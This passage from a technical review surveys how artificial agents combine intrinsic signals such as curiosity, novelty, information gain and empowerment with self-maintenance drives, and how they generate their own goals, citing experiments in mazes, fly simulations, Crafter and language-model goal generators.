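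The common unit doesn't remove the need for weights, because the designer still sets the weight of reward relative to information by choosing the preferences. In Wei's analysis, a designer can turn any reward R(o) into preferences by making P̃(o) proportional to exp(R(o)). Doubling every reward then doubles the information needed to outweigh each one.

Wei also compares active inference with an ideal reward-seeking agent, which needs no separate term for information. The ideal agent takes its future learning into account when it plans, so it values an observation for the extra reward it will make possible. Computing that value is usually intractable. A simpler planner ignores what it will learn along the way, and Wei proves that adding information gain to its reward can close part of the gap between it and the ideal agent. But the bonus also rewards the agent for learning facts that lead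 to no other reward, so it may be "distracted" from its task. An exact conversion from information to reward would differ from fact to fact, depending on how much reward each one leads to.

In some models the information term has no influence. *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (2026) shows that if the world model is linear and its noise is normally distributed with a constant spread, every plan has the same expected information gain. The term influences the choice of plan again when observations are noisier in some places than in others. According to *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026), no current world model of the type LeCun proposes computes the information term. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) proves that the standard scheme maximises reward only when planning one step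 ahead, even with exact beliefs and a known world. A recursive version can maximise reward over longer periods.

Recent applications also reintroduce the choices that the common unit was supposed to settle. In *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap* (2026), the agent estimates information gain from disagreement among several models, and "precision" weights set how much each term counts. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) uses expected free energy to decide when an interaction justifies the computation it requires, but accounts for that computation separately. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) puts information gain and the penalty for seeking it on one scale. Its agent stops consulting cues when the information the next one would add is smaller than the penalty, which comes from uncertainty about how reliable the cues are.

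### The dark room

An agent that wants to avoid surprise should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who takes this to show that "the point of perception and action is not just to reduce surprise".

*Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) replies that the objection confuses two meanings of surprise. The theory measures surprise against the agent's own model, which includes beliefs about the states it normally occupies, so being in the room can be surprising even though nothing in it is unpredictable. An animal that expects to be fed and hydrated would find starving in the dark extremely surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* adds that a bat, unlike a person,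 might well expect to spend long periods in such a room.

This reply works for hunger, but it less clearly explains why an agent would leave a dark room with a charging dock. Under the later formula, a fully charged robot would leave to gain information from the rest of the building, if the trip didn't threaten its charge. Schwartenbeck and colleagues used an earlier formula, in which the value of a plan is the entropy of its outcomes plus their expected utility. An agent using this formula tries to visit outcomes it likes equally about equally often. Schwartenbeck and colleagues suggest that this is why people want more variety in chocolate bars than in cars. But the entropy term also rewards pure chance, such as a fair coin toss, while the information gain term in the later formula does not.

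A weakness of this reply is that most of the explanation comes from the agent's preferences. If the robot's model predicted that it would be in a cupboard, staying there would minimise its surprise. Some defenders have said that agents leave the dark room because they optimistically expect information and benefits outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects that an agent that sought out dark rooms would be just as "optimistic" about sitting in the dark. The theory can therefore accommodate an agent that stays as easily as one that leaves, unless someone specifies the agent's preferences before observing its behaviour.

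### Drives that compete

Cognitive architectures, which are software designs for a complete mind, often keep the needs separate for longer. Schaat, Doblhammer and Dietrich (2014), in *A Multi-level Model of Motivations and Valuations for Cognitive Agents*, compare two of the best known. MicroPsi, by Joscha Bach, has built-in physiological, cognitive and social needs. CLARION, by Ron Sun, has built-in primary drives, from which an agent can acquire secondary ones. The primary drives include food, curiosity, fairness and recognition. CLARION computes the strength of each drive roughly as

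strength = gain × stimulus × deficit + baseline

The deficit measures the internal shortage, and the stimulus measures how relevant the current situation is to the drive. Each drive then supports the goals that would serve it, and CLARION chooses a goal at random, with better-supported goals more likely to be chosen.

Multiplying by the stimulus makes an agent opportunistic. Suppose the robot's deficit is 0.8, its gain is 1 and its baseline is 0. If the sight of the dock counts as a stimulus of 0.9, the drive to charge is 0.72. If the dock is out of sight and the stimulus is 0.1, the drive falls to 0.08. This may be sensible for an animal that finds food everywhere, but it is backwards for a robot with one dock, which most needs to set off when the dock is far away.

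These drives compete on a common scale of strength. Schaat and colleagues' model converts every bodily need into an "intensity" between 0 and 1, which they compare to money. Such architectures differ from a weighted sum mainly in when they convert the signals to a common scale and how they choose afterwards.

### Priorities and limits

A strict priority rule ranks the needs instead of converting them to one scale, and uses a lower need only to choose between actions that are equally good for those above it. Behaviour-based robots combine many simple reactions instead of planning with a detailed model. Yang (2023), in *Utility Theory based Cognitive Modeling in the Application of Robotics*, reports that most of them use a fixed order, with avoiding obstacles and charging the battery first. In Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, each behaviour is a separate layer that can suppress the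 signals of others.

Under a strict ranking that put charge first, a robot at 79 per cent would go on charging while the building remained unmapped. Designers therefore set a threshold, such as enough charge to reach the dock, and let the robot pursue other aims while its charge is above that level.

Al-Husaini and Rolf (2022), in *Getting Priorities Right*, point out that when urgent behaviours block the rest, the agent also can't exploit actions that serve two needs at once. If two equally long routes lead to the dock and one is unmapped, the robot should take the unmapped one, but it has no reason to while its curiosity is switched off.

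Blending the behaviours avoids this loss. The simulated agent in *Insect-inspired modular architectures as inductive biases for reinforcement learning* (2026) has four controllers, which stabilise, avoid, approach and explore. An arbiter turns their priorities into weights and uses them to average the proposed movements. But the average can be worse than any of the proposals. If one controller would steer left around a pillar and another would steer right, averaging the two can send the agent into the pillar. Training favours sparse weights, so that one or a few controllers dominate, which makes such compromises less likely.

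### Diminishing returns

Another approach combines the signals into one number but makes each additional unit of a satisfied need worth less. The homeostatic drive formula has this effect for needs with set points, since it gives large deficits extra weight. C-MORE, the method that Al-Husaini and Rolf use, extends the idea to curiosity:

V = −Σ exp(−(Vₖ − cₖ))

Here Vₖ is the long-run reward the agent expects for objective k. The constant cₖ creates an artificial deficit, so an objective with a large cₖ gets priority until the agent has made up that deficit. The exponential makes the worst-served objective dominate the total.

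Suppose the robot can go to the dock or explore a corridor. The energy constant is 5, the curiosity constant is 0, and going to the dock yields no curiosity reward. When the battery is nearly empty, exploring would leave the robot stranded.

| Battery and choice | Energy value | Curiosity value | Plain sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly empty: dock | 2 | 0 | 2 | −21.1 |
| Nearly empty: corridor, small bonus | −2 | 2 | 0 | −1,096.8 |
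| Nearly empty: corridor, large bonus | −2 | 10 | 8 | −1,096.6 |
| Well charged: dock | 8 | 0 | 8 | −1.05 |
| Well charged: corridor, small bonus | 7 | 2 | 9 | −0.27 |

With the plain sum, any bonus above 4 sends the robot into the corridor even when its battery is nearly empty. No bonus is large enough to do this under C-MORE, because even an infinite one would improve the total by only 1. A hard rule that the robot must always be able to reach the dock also keeps it out of the corridor. Once the robot is well charged, all three methods let it explore.

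However, C-MORE's priority is soft. If going to the dock gave a curiosity value below about −7, a large enough bonus would make the corridor the better choice even with a nearly empty battery. A severe shortage of novelty can therefore override the need for energy, though an abundance of novelty cannot. C-MORE also uses expected values, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of being stranded barely affects its choice, whereas the hard rule would forbid even that risk.

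### Curiosity against self-maintenance

Al-Husaini and Rolf tested C-MORE against a weighted sum in two grid worlds, of 7 by 7 and 7 by 20 cells. The agent began in a closed-off corner with a few modest resources. Better ones lay further away, among cells that damaged it. Every move used 0.1 units of energy, and some cells raised or lowered the agent's energy, its physical health or both. A curiosity signal rewarded it for entering cells it had seldom visited. Energy and health were separate objectives in half of the tests and were added together as one objective in the other half. C-MORE used a constant of 5 for these needs and 0 for curiosity. Each method had ten runs of 100,000 steps in each setting.

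The table gives the percentage of steps at which the agent's reward total for a need was significantly negative.

| World | Need | Weighted sum | C-MORE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Energy and health combined | 43.8 | 1.1 |
| Small | Energy | 96.5 | 1.7 |
| Small | Health | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Large | Energy and health combined | 91.4 | 2.2 |
| Large | Energy | 96.8 | 9.9 |
| Large | Health | 57.5 | 2.2 |

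The agents with the weighted sum over-explored, took needless risks, and neglected their energy and health, but explored no better than C-MORE. In the small world, C-MORE found the three most valuable cells faster and more consistently, and in the large one the two methods explored about equally well.

This is good evidence against adding curiosity at a hand-picked weight, but weaker evidence against sums in general. The curiosity reward could reach about 7.9 per step, while the best cell gave 3 units each of energy and health. Al-Husaini and Rolf chose this scale by hand and do not report trying a smaller one. They acknowledge that they tested only one kind of curiosity and a limited range of priority constants. The agents also returned to the start every 100 or 250 steps and could not run out of energy, so a negative total meant that they had maintained themselves poorly, not that they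 had died. C-MORE also reduces everything to one number, so its success is evidence against fixed weights between signals but doesn't rule out a common scale.

### How much the units still matter

A designer who uses diminishing returns must still choose units. In *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) tested several functions with diminishing returns as a way to make agents safer. Their agents earned a reward for performance and a separate penalty for side effects, such as dropping a bottle. One function was 1 − e^(−x), which closely resembles the formula behind C-MORE. Another used the same formula for losses but ln(x + 1) for gains, so a gain of 3 counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 as −19.1. A rival method gave the penalty priority up to a threshold and then maximised performance.

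Smith and colleagues then multiplied one of the two rewards by factors from 0.01 to 100. These are the average scores during learning in a world where dropped bottles break:

| Change | 1 − e^(−x) | Logarithm for gains | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| Performance reward × 100 | −16.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 |
| Side-effect penalty × 100 | 4.0 | −4.3 | −0.2 |

The logarithmic version performed well with a larger performance reward but poorly with a larger penalty, and no function was best in every case. By the end of training, all the agents had learned the tasks about equally well. To compare them, Smith and colleagues needed a single score, so they used a weighted sum in which one unit of penalty counted as much as 10 to 50 units of performance.

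Rules that protect the worst-served objective can also stop an agent from acting. If each action had a one-in-ten chance of harming any given objective, only about 4 per cent of actions would harm none of 30 objectives. An agent that judged every action by its worst effect would usually do nothing. Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help when such a rule blocks the action that scores highest on a plain sum of the objectives and leaves no usable alternative.

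### What evidence would decide

A fair test would tune the weighted sum as carefully as the alternatives, then move all the agents to new worlds without retuning them. A run would have to end when the agent ran out of energy. If one set of weights kept agents alive and exploring whether the dock was near or far, a fixed weighted sum would be enough. If the weights had to change with every building while a single threshold continued to work, the case for priorities would be much stronger.

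Researchers could also measure the trade-off directly by raising the curiosity bonus at each battery level until the agent left its dock. If the agent adds the signals together, a large enough bonus will make it leave at any battery level. With diminishing returns, the required bonus rises steeply as the battery drains, until no bonus is enough. With a hard limit, bonuses abruptly stop working at the threshold. Offering the same bonuses with a small chance of being stranded would distinguish the last two cases, because only the hard limit rules out every such risk.

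The same test would work on animals. The hungry rats that explored fresh bedding before eating were not following a strict rule that food comes first, but after 24 hours without food they may still have been far from the level of hunger, if there is one, at which it always would. Repeating the experiment at several levels of hunger, with more or less to explore, would show whether the amount of novelty needed to draw them away from food rises smoothly with hunger or whether, past some point, no amount is enough.

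## Which signals account for exploration in animals, people and machines

Researchers can measure how strongly exploration competes with food by offering hungry rats more and more to explore, but they need other methods to tell whether the rats are seeking novelty, information or control.

### How to test a signal

The most practical test of a signal is to give it to an agent and measure how well the agent later collects rewards. If agents differ only in their signal, a better score is evidence that the signal is useful, but not that animals use it, since evolution could have produced a different signal that works well enough.

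Researchers can also measure exploration directly, such as by how much of its world an agent visits. These measures require no reward, but some are almost the same as the signal being tested. In *Merits of Curiosity* (Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2025), the novelty reward for a state is −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of past steps spent there. Over a long run, the average reward is the entropy of the agent's visits. If the mapping robot divided its time equally between four rooms, it would average 2 bits per step. If it spent 85 per cent of its time in one room and 5 per cent in each of the others, it would average 0.85 bits. A novelty signal therefore has a built-in advantage when the test measures how evenly an agent visits its world.

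Comparisons with living explorers bear more directly on what animals want. Poli and colleagues, whose abstract Bownds (2026) quotes in *Curiosity shapes brain-like architectures and functions*, studied curiosity in 275 infants and built the same mechanisms into artificial networks. With added biophysical limits, the networks developed complex, brain-like structure. Such a result shows that a mechanism can produce something seen in nature, but other mechanisms might produce it too. Brain recordings can rule out some of them, because a candidate then has to match an animal's brain activity as well as its movements.

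### Different worlds favour different signals

Gruaz and colleagues wrote a program that generates mazes of 100 states, most with four rooms joined by corridors. They ran agents, each with one of six signals, in 50 mazes of each type for 2,000 steps at a time. All the agents learned a world model in the same way and used it to plan. Gruaz and colleagues then measured how many states each agent had found, how accurate its model was and how evenly it had spread its visits.

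The best signal changed with the maze:

| Feature of the maze | Signal that did well | Signal that did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Many one-way links lead into one room | Novelty, which favours rarely visited states | Surprise and information gain, because trying every action keeps returning the agent to that room |
| Many one-way links lead out of one room | Surprise and information gain, for building an accurate model | Novelty, because the agent avoids going back to test the remaining links |
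| Moves in one room have random results | Novelty, for even visits | Surprise, because the agent stays in the random room |
| Paths branch like a tree | Information gain | Novelty, because the agent misses parallel branches |

On average across 135 types of maze, agents seeking information gain were best at finding states and building a model, while agents seeking novelty visited states most evenly. Gruaz and colleagues found the same pattern when they hid a reward. Agents seeking information gain did best when the reward was there from the start or appeared later at an announced location. Novelty seekers did best when it appeared later without an announcement, because they had kept revisiting states throughout the maze.

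An equal mixture of novelty and information gain came close to the best score on all three measures of exploration. This mixture is a fixed weighted sum, a method that worked badly for Al-Husaini and Rolf's agents. But these mazes had no batteries to drain and no cells that caused damage, so exploration never conflicted with a bodily need.

Empowerment did very badly, mainly because of how the agents estimated it. They predicted the result of action a in state s as

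P̂(s′|s,a) = (C(s,a,s′) + 1/N) / (C(s,a) + 1)

where C counts past experiences and N is the number of states. An untried action therefore seems equally likely to lead anywhere. Suppose a junction has four reliable exits in a world of 100 states. Its true empowerment is 2 bits, but the formula gives 0 bits before the agent has tried any exit, about 0.9 after one try of each and about 1.8 after nine. The agent stays where it has already been because unfamiliar places appear to offer no control. When Gruaz and colleagues gave it an accurate model instead, it spent most of its time in the room with links to everywhere else. The result counts against this estimate of control as a guide to unknown places, but not against control as something worth seeking in known ones.

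These differences also complicate experiments on people. In 2021, Xu and colleagues found that novelty was the main drive of human exploration in a world resembling a straight line of states with many links back to a trap. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues compared models that seek novelty with models that seek information gain, and also favoured novelty. In Gruaz and colleagues' simulations, novelty was among the best signals in the straight-line world, but one of the worst for finding states and building a model when the states branched like a tree. Gruaz and colleagues recommend repeating Xu and colleagues' experiment in a branching world. If people still seek novelty where it works poorly, the case for a general novelty drive will be much stronger.

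*How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* treats the main signals as variations on one objective, which is to seek a wide variety of future paths. Even if this is mathematically possible, the variations make different predictions. In these mazes, agents that sought a variety of paths performed somewhere between surprise seekers and agents that moved at random.

### Twenty signals in the body of a fly

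Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, tested 20 intrinsic signals against the behaviour and brain activity of fruit flies. Their evidence from living flies came from recordings published by Brezovec and colleagues in 2023, in which nine flies walked on a floating ball in the dark with their heads fixed in place. Activity in one small brain region, part of the inferior posterior slope, weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

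The simulated fly had a realistic body, and every tenth of a second its policy chose one of seven actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. Kutscher and colleagues trained a separate policy on each signal for 50 million decisions, with no external reward, in arenas containing obstacles and smells. They then stopped all learning and tested each policy in nine 30-minute runs, with the fly on a virtual ball and no light or odour.

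Nine of the 20 methods produced agents that never turned or turned in only one direction. Only two produced agents whose turns were about as predictable as the flies', or more so, both from internal activity and from earlier movement. These were DIAYN, which rewards an agent for learning recognisably different skills, and Never Give Up, a curiosity method. The table gives the accuracy of the predictions; guessing would score 50 per cent.

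| | From internal activity | From earlier movement | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 66.5% | 60.5% | 1.10 |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% | 1.10 |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% | 0.99 |

DIAYN matched the flies on the ratio. On internal activity alone, Never Give Up was much closer to the flies, while DIAYN was nearly 16 percentage points more predictable than they were. Kutscher and colleagues emphasise the ratio because an agent that always circles the same way is easy to predict even without any sign of an internal plan. For example, the earlier movements of one curiosity agent predicted its turns with 92.2 per cent accuracy, but its internal activity did not match the flies'.

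Two further comparisons favoured DIAYN. Some flies turn mostly left and others mostly right, and DIAYN's nine runs, each with a different skill, covered more of this range than any other method. An untrained network with the same schedule of skills covered a much narrower range, so the variety came from learning. In the flies, the difference between activity in the two halves of the brain region correlated with turning speed (r = 0.191), and the sum of the two correlated with forward speed (r = 0.429). A pair of activity patterns in the DIAYN network had similar correlations, of 0.153 and 0.413. The best pair in the untrained network had correlations of 0.021 and 0.113.

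It's less clear what we can infer from the match about an individual fly. A DIAYN policy receives its skill number as an input, and a skill that favours right turns makes the next turn easier to predict even without a plan for that turn. Kutscher and colleagues likewise interpret the early activity as part of a lasting strategy. They suggest that each fly has one fairly fixed way of exploring, and that evolution favoured a mixture of strategies that together cover more ground. In that case, DIAYN's objective would describe the result of selection across a population, and no single fly would need to compute it.

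The ranking also depends on the set-up. All 20 methods shared the same training settings, which may have suited some better than others, and the seven built-in actions limited the agents mostly to walking and turning. An earlier study of simulated zebrafish, from the same research programme, favoured exploration based on a world model, so the best match may vary with the animal, just as the best signal in the mazes varied with the environment.

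### Children, adults and agents in one game

*Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares people and agents in Crafter, the survival game in which Ji and colleagues trained agents to seek empowerment. In the study, 26 children aged 8 or older and 24 adults played for up to 20 minutes, with no goal and no visible score. Each agent had a million steps. Some agents earned rewards for the variety of states they visited, and others for reaching the edge of familiar territory, a proxy for information gain. A control group of agents earned rewards for the game's achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe.

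The adults scored higher than both kinds of intrinsically motivated agent on all five of the study's measures of exploration, although each adult took only about 2,700 actions. The agents that sought unfamiliar territory did about as well as the children, except that they covered less of the map. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that people have more effective intrinsic motivation. Prior knowledge is at least as good an explanation, because the agents started with none, whereas an adult already knows that pickaxes are for mining.

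Lidayan and colleagues also calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's record. Adults who unlocked more achievements scored higher on all three. Among children, achievements correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025), an earlier version of the study, found no consistent link between achievements and information gain in either group.

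The way information gain was measured may explain the children's result. The measure adds log(1 + n) for every combination of situation and action that a player has tried n times, so the first try adds 0.69 and the tenth only 0.10, whether or not the action has any effect. A child can therefore score well without making progress in the game, for example by trying to eat a rock and then to drink a tree.

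The correlations for entropy and empowerment are partly built into the measures. Lidayan and colleagues added up each player's empowerment across all the situations in that player's record. Each situation in which a player has found two actions with different, reliable results adds at least one bit, so exploring more raises the total, whatever the reason for exploring. Entropy has a similar problem because the state includes the player's inventory, so each new tool creates new states.

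The agents' results confirm that a high score on a signal need not come from pursuing that signal. Neither group of intrinsically motivated agents had higher entropy or empowerment than the control group, which was rewarded for neither. The agents trained to seek entropy had the lowest entropy of all the trained agents. Their reward measured variety in the raw description of the game, including trivial differences in the surroundings, while the researchers' measure ignored most of these differences.

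Some players talked to themselves as they played. Among the ten children who spoke enough to analyse, those who more often stated goals, such as "I need to mine some stuff", unlocked more achievements on average (r = 0.80). Asking questions had no clear link to achievements. The result for goals is tentative because the sample is so small, and keen players may simply state more goals and also unlock more achievements.

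### What an intervention would have to change

A correlation between empowerment and exploration could mean that people explore to gain control, that exploring produces control, or that something else produces both. Lidayan and colleagues found signs of a shared cause among the children. Those who discovered a wide range of achievements also tended to get further along chains of dependent achievements. The pattern was clearest among low scorers, which suggests differences in effort or ability.

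With machines, researchers can replace the reward and retrain the agent. Ji and colleagues did this in Crafter and showed that control can drive this kind of exploration. To test whether it does so in people, an experimenter would have to change how much control a situation offers while keeping its novelty the same.

Suppose a crafting table in the game makes four decorative objects. For one group of players, it makes whichever object they choose. For the other, it makes one at random. If the first group chooses each object equally often, both groups see the same variety, but the first has 2 bits of control over the outcome and the second has none. If players want control, the first group should use the table more than the second, but if they want variety, both groups should use it equally. The objects must have no practical use, or the first group might use the table more just to get an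 object they need.

Gruaz and colleagues propose separating the signals by building a world with a different attraction for each. Once their simulated agents knew a maze with four types of room, they spent their time in different places:

| Signal | Where the agent spends its time |
|---|---|
| Novelty | Almost evenly across the maze |
| Surprise | The room where moves have random results |
| Information gain | Wherever random moves take it, since nothing is left to learn |
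| Empowerment | The room with links to many other places |

Comparing where agents go distinguishes these signals better than looking for them in brain activity. When Gruaz and colleagues computed all the signals for an agent wandering at random through an unfamiliar maze, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 with each other. A brain region that tracked one would therefore appear to track the other, even though agents seeking them end up in different rooms.

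One useful experiment would be to raise some flies in surroundings where turning left and turning right have the same consequences. If each fly learns its strategy because different turns lead to recognisably different experiences, these flies should develop weaker preferences for one side, but if the preferences are inherited, upbringing should make little difference. Silencing the region whose activity predicts turns would be less useful, because it would show whether the region helps to cause turns but not which signal shaped it.

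Some exploration may be random, with no signal guiding each choice. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, analysed more than 1.2 million trials from 1,392 people in a task where exploring is worth more when more choices remain. People's choices varied more when more choices remained. Neural networks predicted the choices better than the standard model did, but they were still less accurate when more trials remained. The networks could have missed a pattern that depends on something outside the data, such as a passing thought. Even if the variability is random, a signal could still set its level, as in Shan and colleagues' search agents, whose choices became less random as their batteries ran down.

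## How agents turn signals into goals

A signal can train the mapping robot to drive to its dock whenever its battery runs low, even if nothing inside the robot represents the dock as a destination. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, describe what else an agent needs in order to have goals. They start from a definition in psychology, in which a goal is a mental representation of a future object that an organism is committed to approach or avoid. In a program, a goal has two parts:

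g = (z, R)

Here z is a compact description of the goal, such as a pair of map coordinates or a sentence, and R is an achievement function, which measures how close the agent is to the goal. For the goal of reaching the dock, z could be the dock's coordinates, and R could return 1 when the robot is within ten centimetres of them and 0 otherwise.

An agent is autotelic (from the Greek for "self" and "end") if it sets its own goals and computes its own reward for reaching them. A curiosity signal rewards a robot for what it learns on the way to the north corridor, whereas an autotelic robot that has chosen the corridor as its goal rewards itself for getting there.

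### The autotelic loop

The agent repeats five steps:

1. **Represent.** It keeps a collection of possible goals, each with a description and an achievement function.
2. **Choose.** It looks at its situation and picks a goal.
3. **Attempt.** It acts on a goal-conditioned policy, which takes both the state and the goal as inputs. At the same junction, the robot can therefore turn left for one goal and right for another.
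4. **Score.** It applies the achievement function to what happened.
5. **Update.** It improves its policy and, in more advanced agents, its collection of goals, its achievement functions and its way of choosing.

An agent can also learn from failed attempts. If a robot sets out for its dock and ends up in the kitchen, it can score the same journey as a successful trip to the kitchen. This technique, called hindsight relabelling, greatly reduces how much experience an agent needs.

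In most of the systems that Colas and colleagues survey, designers supply the goals and achievement functions, and the agent only chooses among them. Skill-discovery methods such as DIAYN instead learn an achievement function, in the form of a classifier that predicts which skill the agent is using. But an agent that draws its goals from states it has already visited will seldom aim for anything new. IMAGINE, a 2020 system, addresses this by combining familiar words into descriptions of new goals. A robot using this approach could encounter a red door and a blue box, then set out to find a red box.

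### Choosing what to practise

When many goals are trivial or impossible, an agent that chooses at random wastes most of its time. Learning progress can guide the choice if the agent measures its success at each goal instead of its prediction errors. Suppose the mapping robot has recorded its success rates over two successive periods:

| Goal | Earlier success | Latest success (r) | Learning progress | Difficulty score, 4r(1 − r) |
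|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the dock from the next room | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Reach the dock from the far wing | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Get through a locked door | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Call a coin toss correctly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |

Learning progress selects the trip from the far wing, the only goal at which the robot is improving. The simpler rule in the last column favours goals that the agent achieves about half the time, so it ranks the coin toss highest, although practice cannot improve the results. Colas and colleagues warn that measures of intermediate difficulty have this weakness wherever outcomes are partly random.

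Many agents use the absolute size of the change, so that they also return to goals they are forgetting. If the robot's success at the easy trip fell from 0.95 to 0.75, its absolute progress would be 0.20, and it would practise that trip again. But random variation also counts as progress under this measure. With 20 tosses in each period, luck alone would change the robot's measured success at the coin toss by about 0.13 on average, almost as much as its real improvement on the far wing. More attempts would reduce the error, but an agent with thousands of goals can't make hundreds of attempts at each.

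In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) used a language model to share evidence between similar goals. Their agent, itself a small language model, practised in a text world with goals ranging from grasping an object to growing a carnivore, which first requires growing plants. Of its 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible and 0.1 per cent involved carnivores. An agent choosing at random would attempt a carnivore goal only about 500 times in 500,000 training episodes.

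A second copy of the language model learned to predict the agent's chance of success, C, from the description of a goal. The agent compared the current predictions with those from an earlier version of the predictor:

progress(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

The agent chose goals in proportion to this number, with some random choices. It was the only agent without expert-made groups of goals to reach 90 per cent success in every category. An agent that tracked progress over expert-made groups learned faster, because all the impossible goals were in one group, which it could easily discard. On goals outside the training set, Gaven and colleagues' method had an average prediction error of 0.11, compared with 0.53 for a method that tracked each goal separately. People still wrote every goal and decided what counted as success.

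### Language models as goal generators

Newer systems give both of those jobs to a language model. In *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026), the model reads a game's source code, proposes skills and writes a success test for each one in Python. The test for making a stone pickaxe checks whether the agent's inventory contains one. Each program also lists what the skill requires, so an agent without stone switches to the separate skill of mining it. The language model then selects proposals that are correct, feasible and different from existing skills. Finally, the system measures learning progress by training a copy of the agent, and keeps a skill only if the agent's success rate at it rises by at least 0.05.

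Bornemann and colleagues tested the system on a version of the survival game Crafter after removing every mention of the game's 22 achievements from the material the model read. They compared it with OMNI and ELLM, two earlier systems in which a language model proposes goals.

| System | Median success over 22 achievements | Mean success |
|---|---|---|
| CODE-SHARP | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| CODE-SHARP with fixed lists of steps | 38.9% | 44.2% |
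| OMNI | 15.8% | 39.2% |
| ELLM | 8.1% | 39.8% |

The gap looks larger in the medians than in the means because the weaker agents mastered the easy achievements but almost never managed the hard ones. The second row shows the results when each skill contained its full sequence of steps instead of calling other skills. Most of the advantage disappeared, so how the system connects its goals matters more here than the model's ability to generate them.

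A longer run in a larger game produced about 90 skills. In a dark mine, one skill rewarded the agent for walking to the edge of the light and another for placing a torch there. The agent explored the mine by alternating between them. When a language model planned which skills to use, the agent scored 50.5 on four difficult tasks, compared with 47.9 for an agent trained on the game's own rewards and then on each task. The language model's prior knowledge contributes to such results. When Bornemann and colleagues gave the model less information about the environment, performance depended heavily on what the model had learned in pretraining.

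Robots can also set themselves goals before anyone gives them a task. In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) built RATs, a system in which a language model proposes tasks for a robot arm, writes programs to carry them out, and saves parts of the successful programs as reusable skills. To choose a task, the system multiplies novelty by the difficulty score 4r(1 − r), where r is an estimate of its success with the skills the task needs. Novelty is 1/√(N + 1) for an object and skill that the robot has tried together N times. A combination tried three times, with r at 0.5, scores 0.5. An untried one with r at 0.9 scores 0.36, so the robot practises the more familiar task.

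After 50 rounds of play, Zhang, Ge and colleagues froze the saved skills and gave them to agents facing new tasks in simulation:

| Skills from | Success with a standard agent | Success with the full RATs system |
|---|---|---|
| No play | 23.2% | 36.3% |
| Random play | 24.7% | 38.3% |
| Play guided by the score | 32.3% | 44.3% |

Random play barely helped, so the benefit of play depended on choosing the tasks well. But more than half of the total improvement, from 23.2 to 44.3 per cent, came from the system's better planning and error checking, which worked without any play. A physical robot succeeded in 31 of 80 trials with the skills and 24 of 80 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

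Other designs change the order of the loop or the size of the steps. The model in *Explorer-Zero* (2026) begins without a task, takes about 10 to 20 actions in a simulated household and then declares an interesting task that someone could do there. In *HERAKLES* (2025), a language model chooses among goals that a lower-level policy is likely to achieve, and each mastered goal becomes a single skill that the model can use to pursue harder ones.

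A language model without special training is poor at deciding what to do next over a long period. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) reports that an agent asked to generate its own goals repeated tasks, reacted strongly to the wording of its prompt and failed to recognise what was worth remembering. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) points out that the agent's designers had built in task generation as an explicit stage, so the experiment does not show what an agent would do without any goal-generating mechanism.

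### Goals from values and human purposes

A goal can also come from a broad value, such as keeping a home in order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Values and Behavior*, built a simulated household agent, ValuePlanner, with seven values: physical security, security of the surroundings, pleasure, stimulation, achievement, stewardship and enrichment. They adapted the list from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. A set of weights w defines the agent's personality, and its aim is to maximise

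Σₜ w · ΔVₜ

where ΔVₜ lists how much step t adds to each value. Suppose tidying a room adds 3 to stewardship and 2 to the security of the surroundings, while playing a game adds 4 to pleasure. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 on those three values, tidying is worth 2.2 and the game 0.8. With weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, tidying is worth 0.5 and the game 3.2. The same home therefore gives rise to different goals.

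In ValuePlanner, a language model proposes a sequence of goals, and further calls to the model criticise and revise it. A conventional planning program then works out the actions or establishes that a goal is unreachable. Across ten combinations of personality and starting condition, ValuePlanner gained an average of 17.08 units of value, compared with 11.91 for the best rival, and used a wider range of actions. A language model assigned these scores, so part of the gain may reflect agreement between models, although 13 human judges comparing pairs of runs mostly preferred the same runs as the model. ValuePlanner's behaviour did not reveal its assigned personality more clearly than its rivals' behaviour did. It scored 0.80 on a measure of how well an observer could recover the personality's weights, within the rivals' range of 0.75 to 0.81.

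Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, start from a person's request instead. Their robot's language models first ask questions until the user confirms that they have understood the purpose. They then divide it into "missions" with weights, and write a drive for each one. If the user wants a red apple on the right side of a table, where the horizontal position x exceeds 0.5, the drive is

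D = max(0, 0.5 − x)

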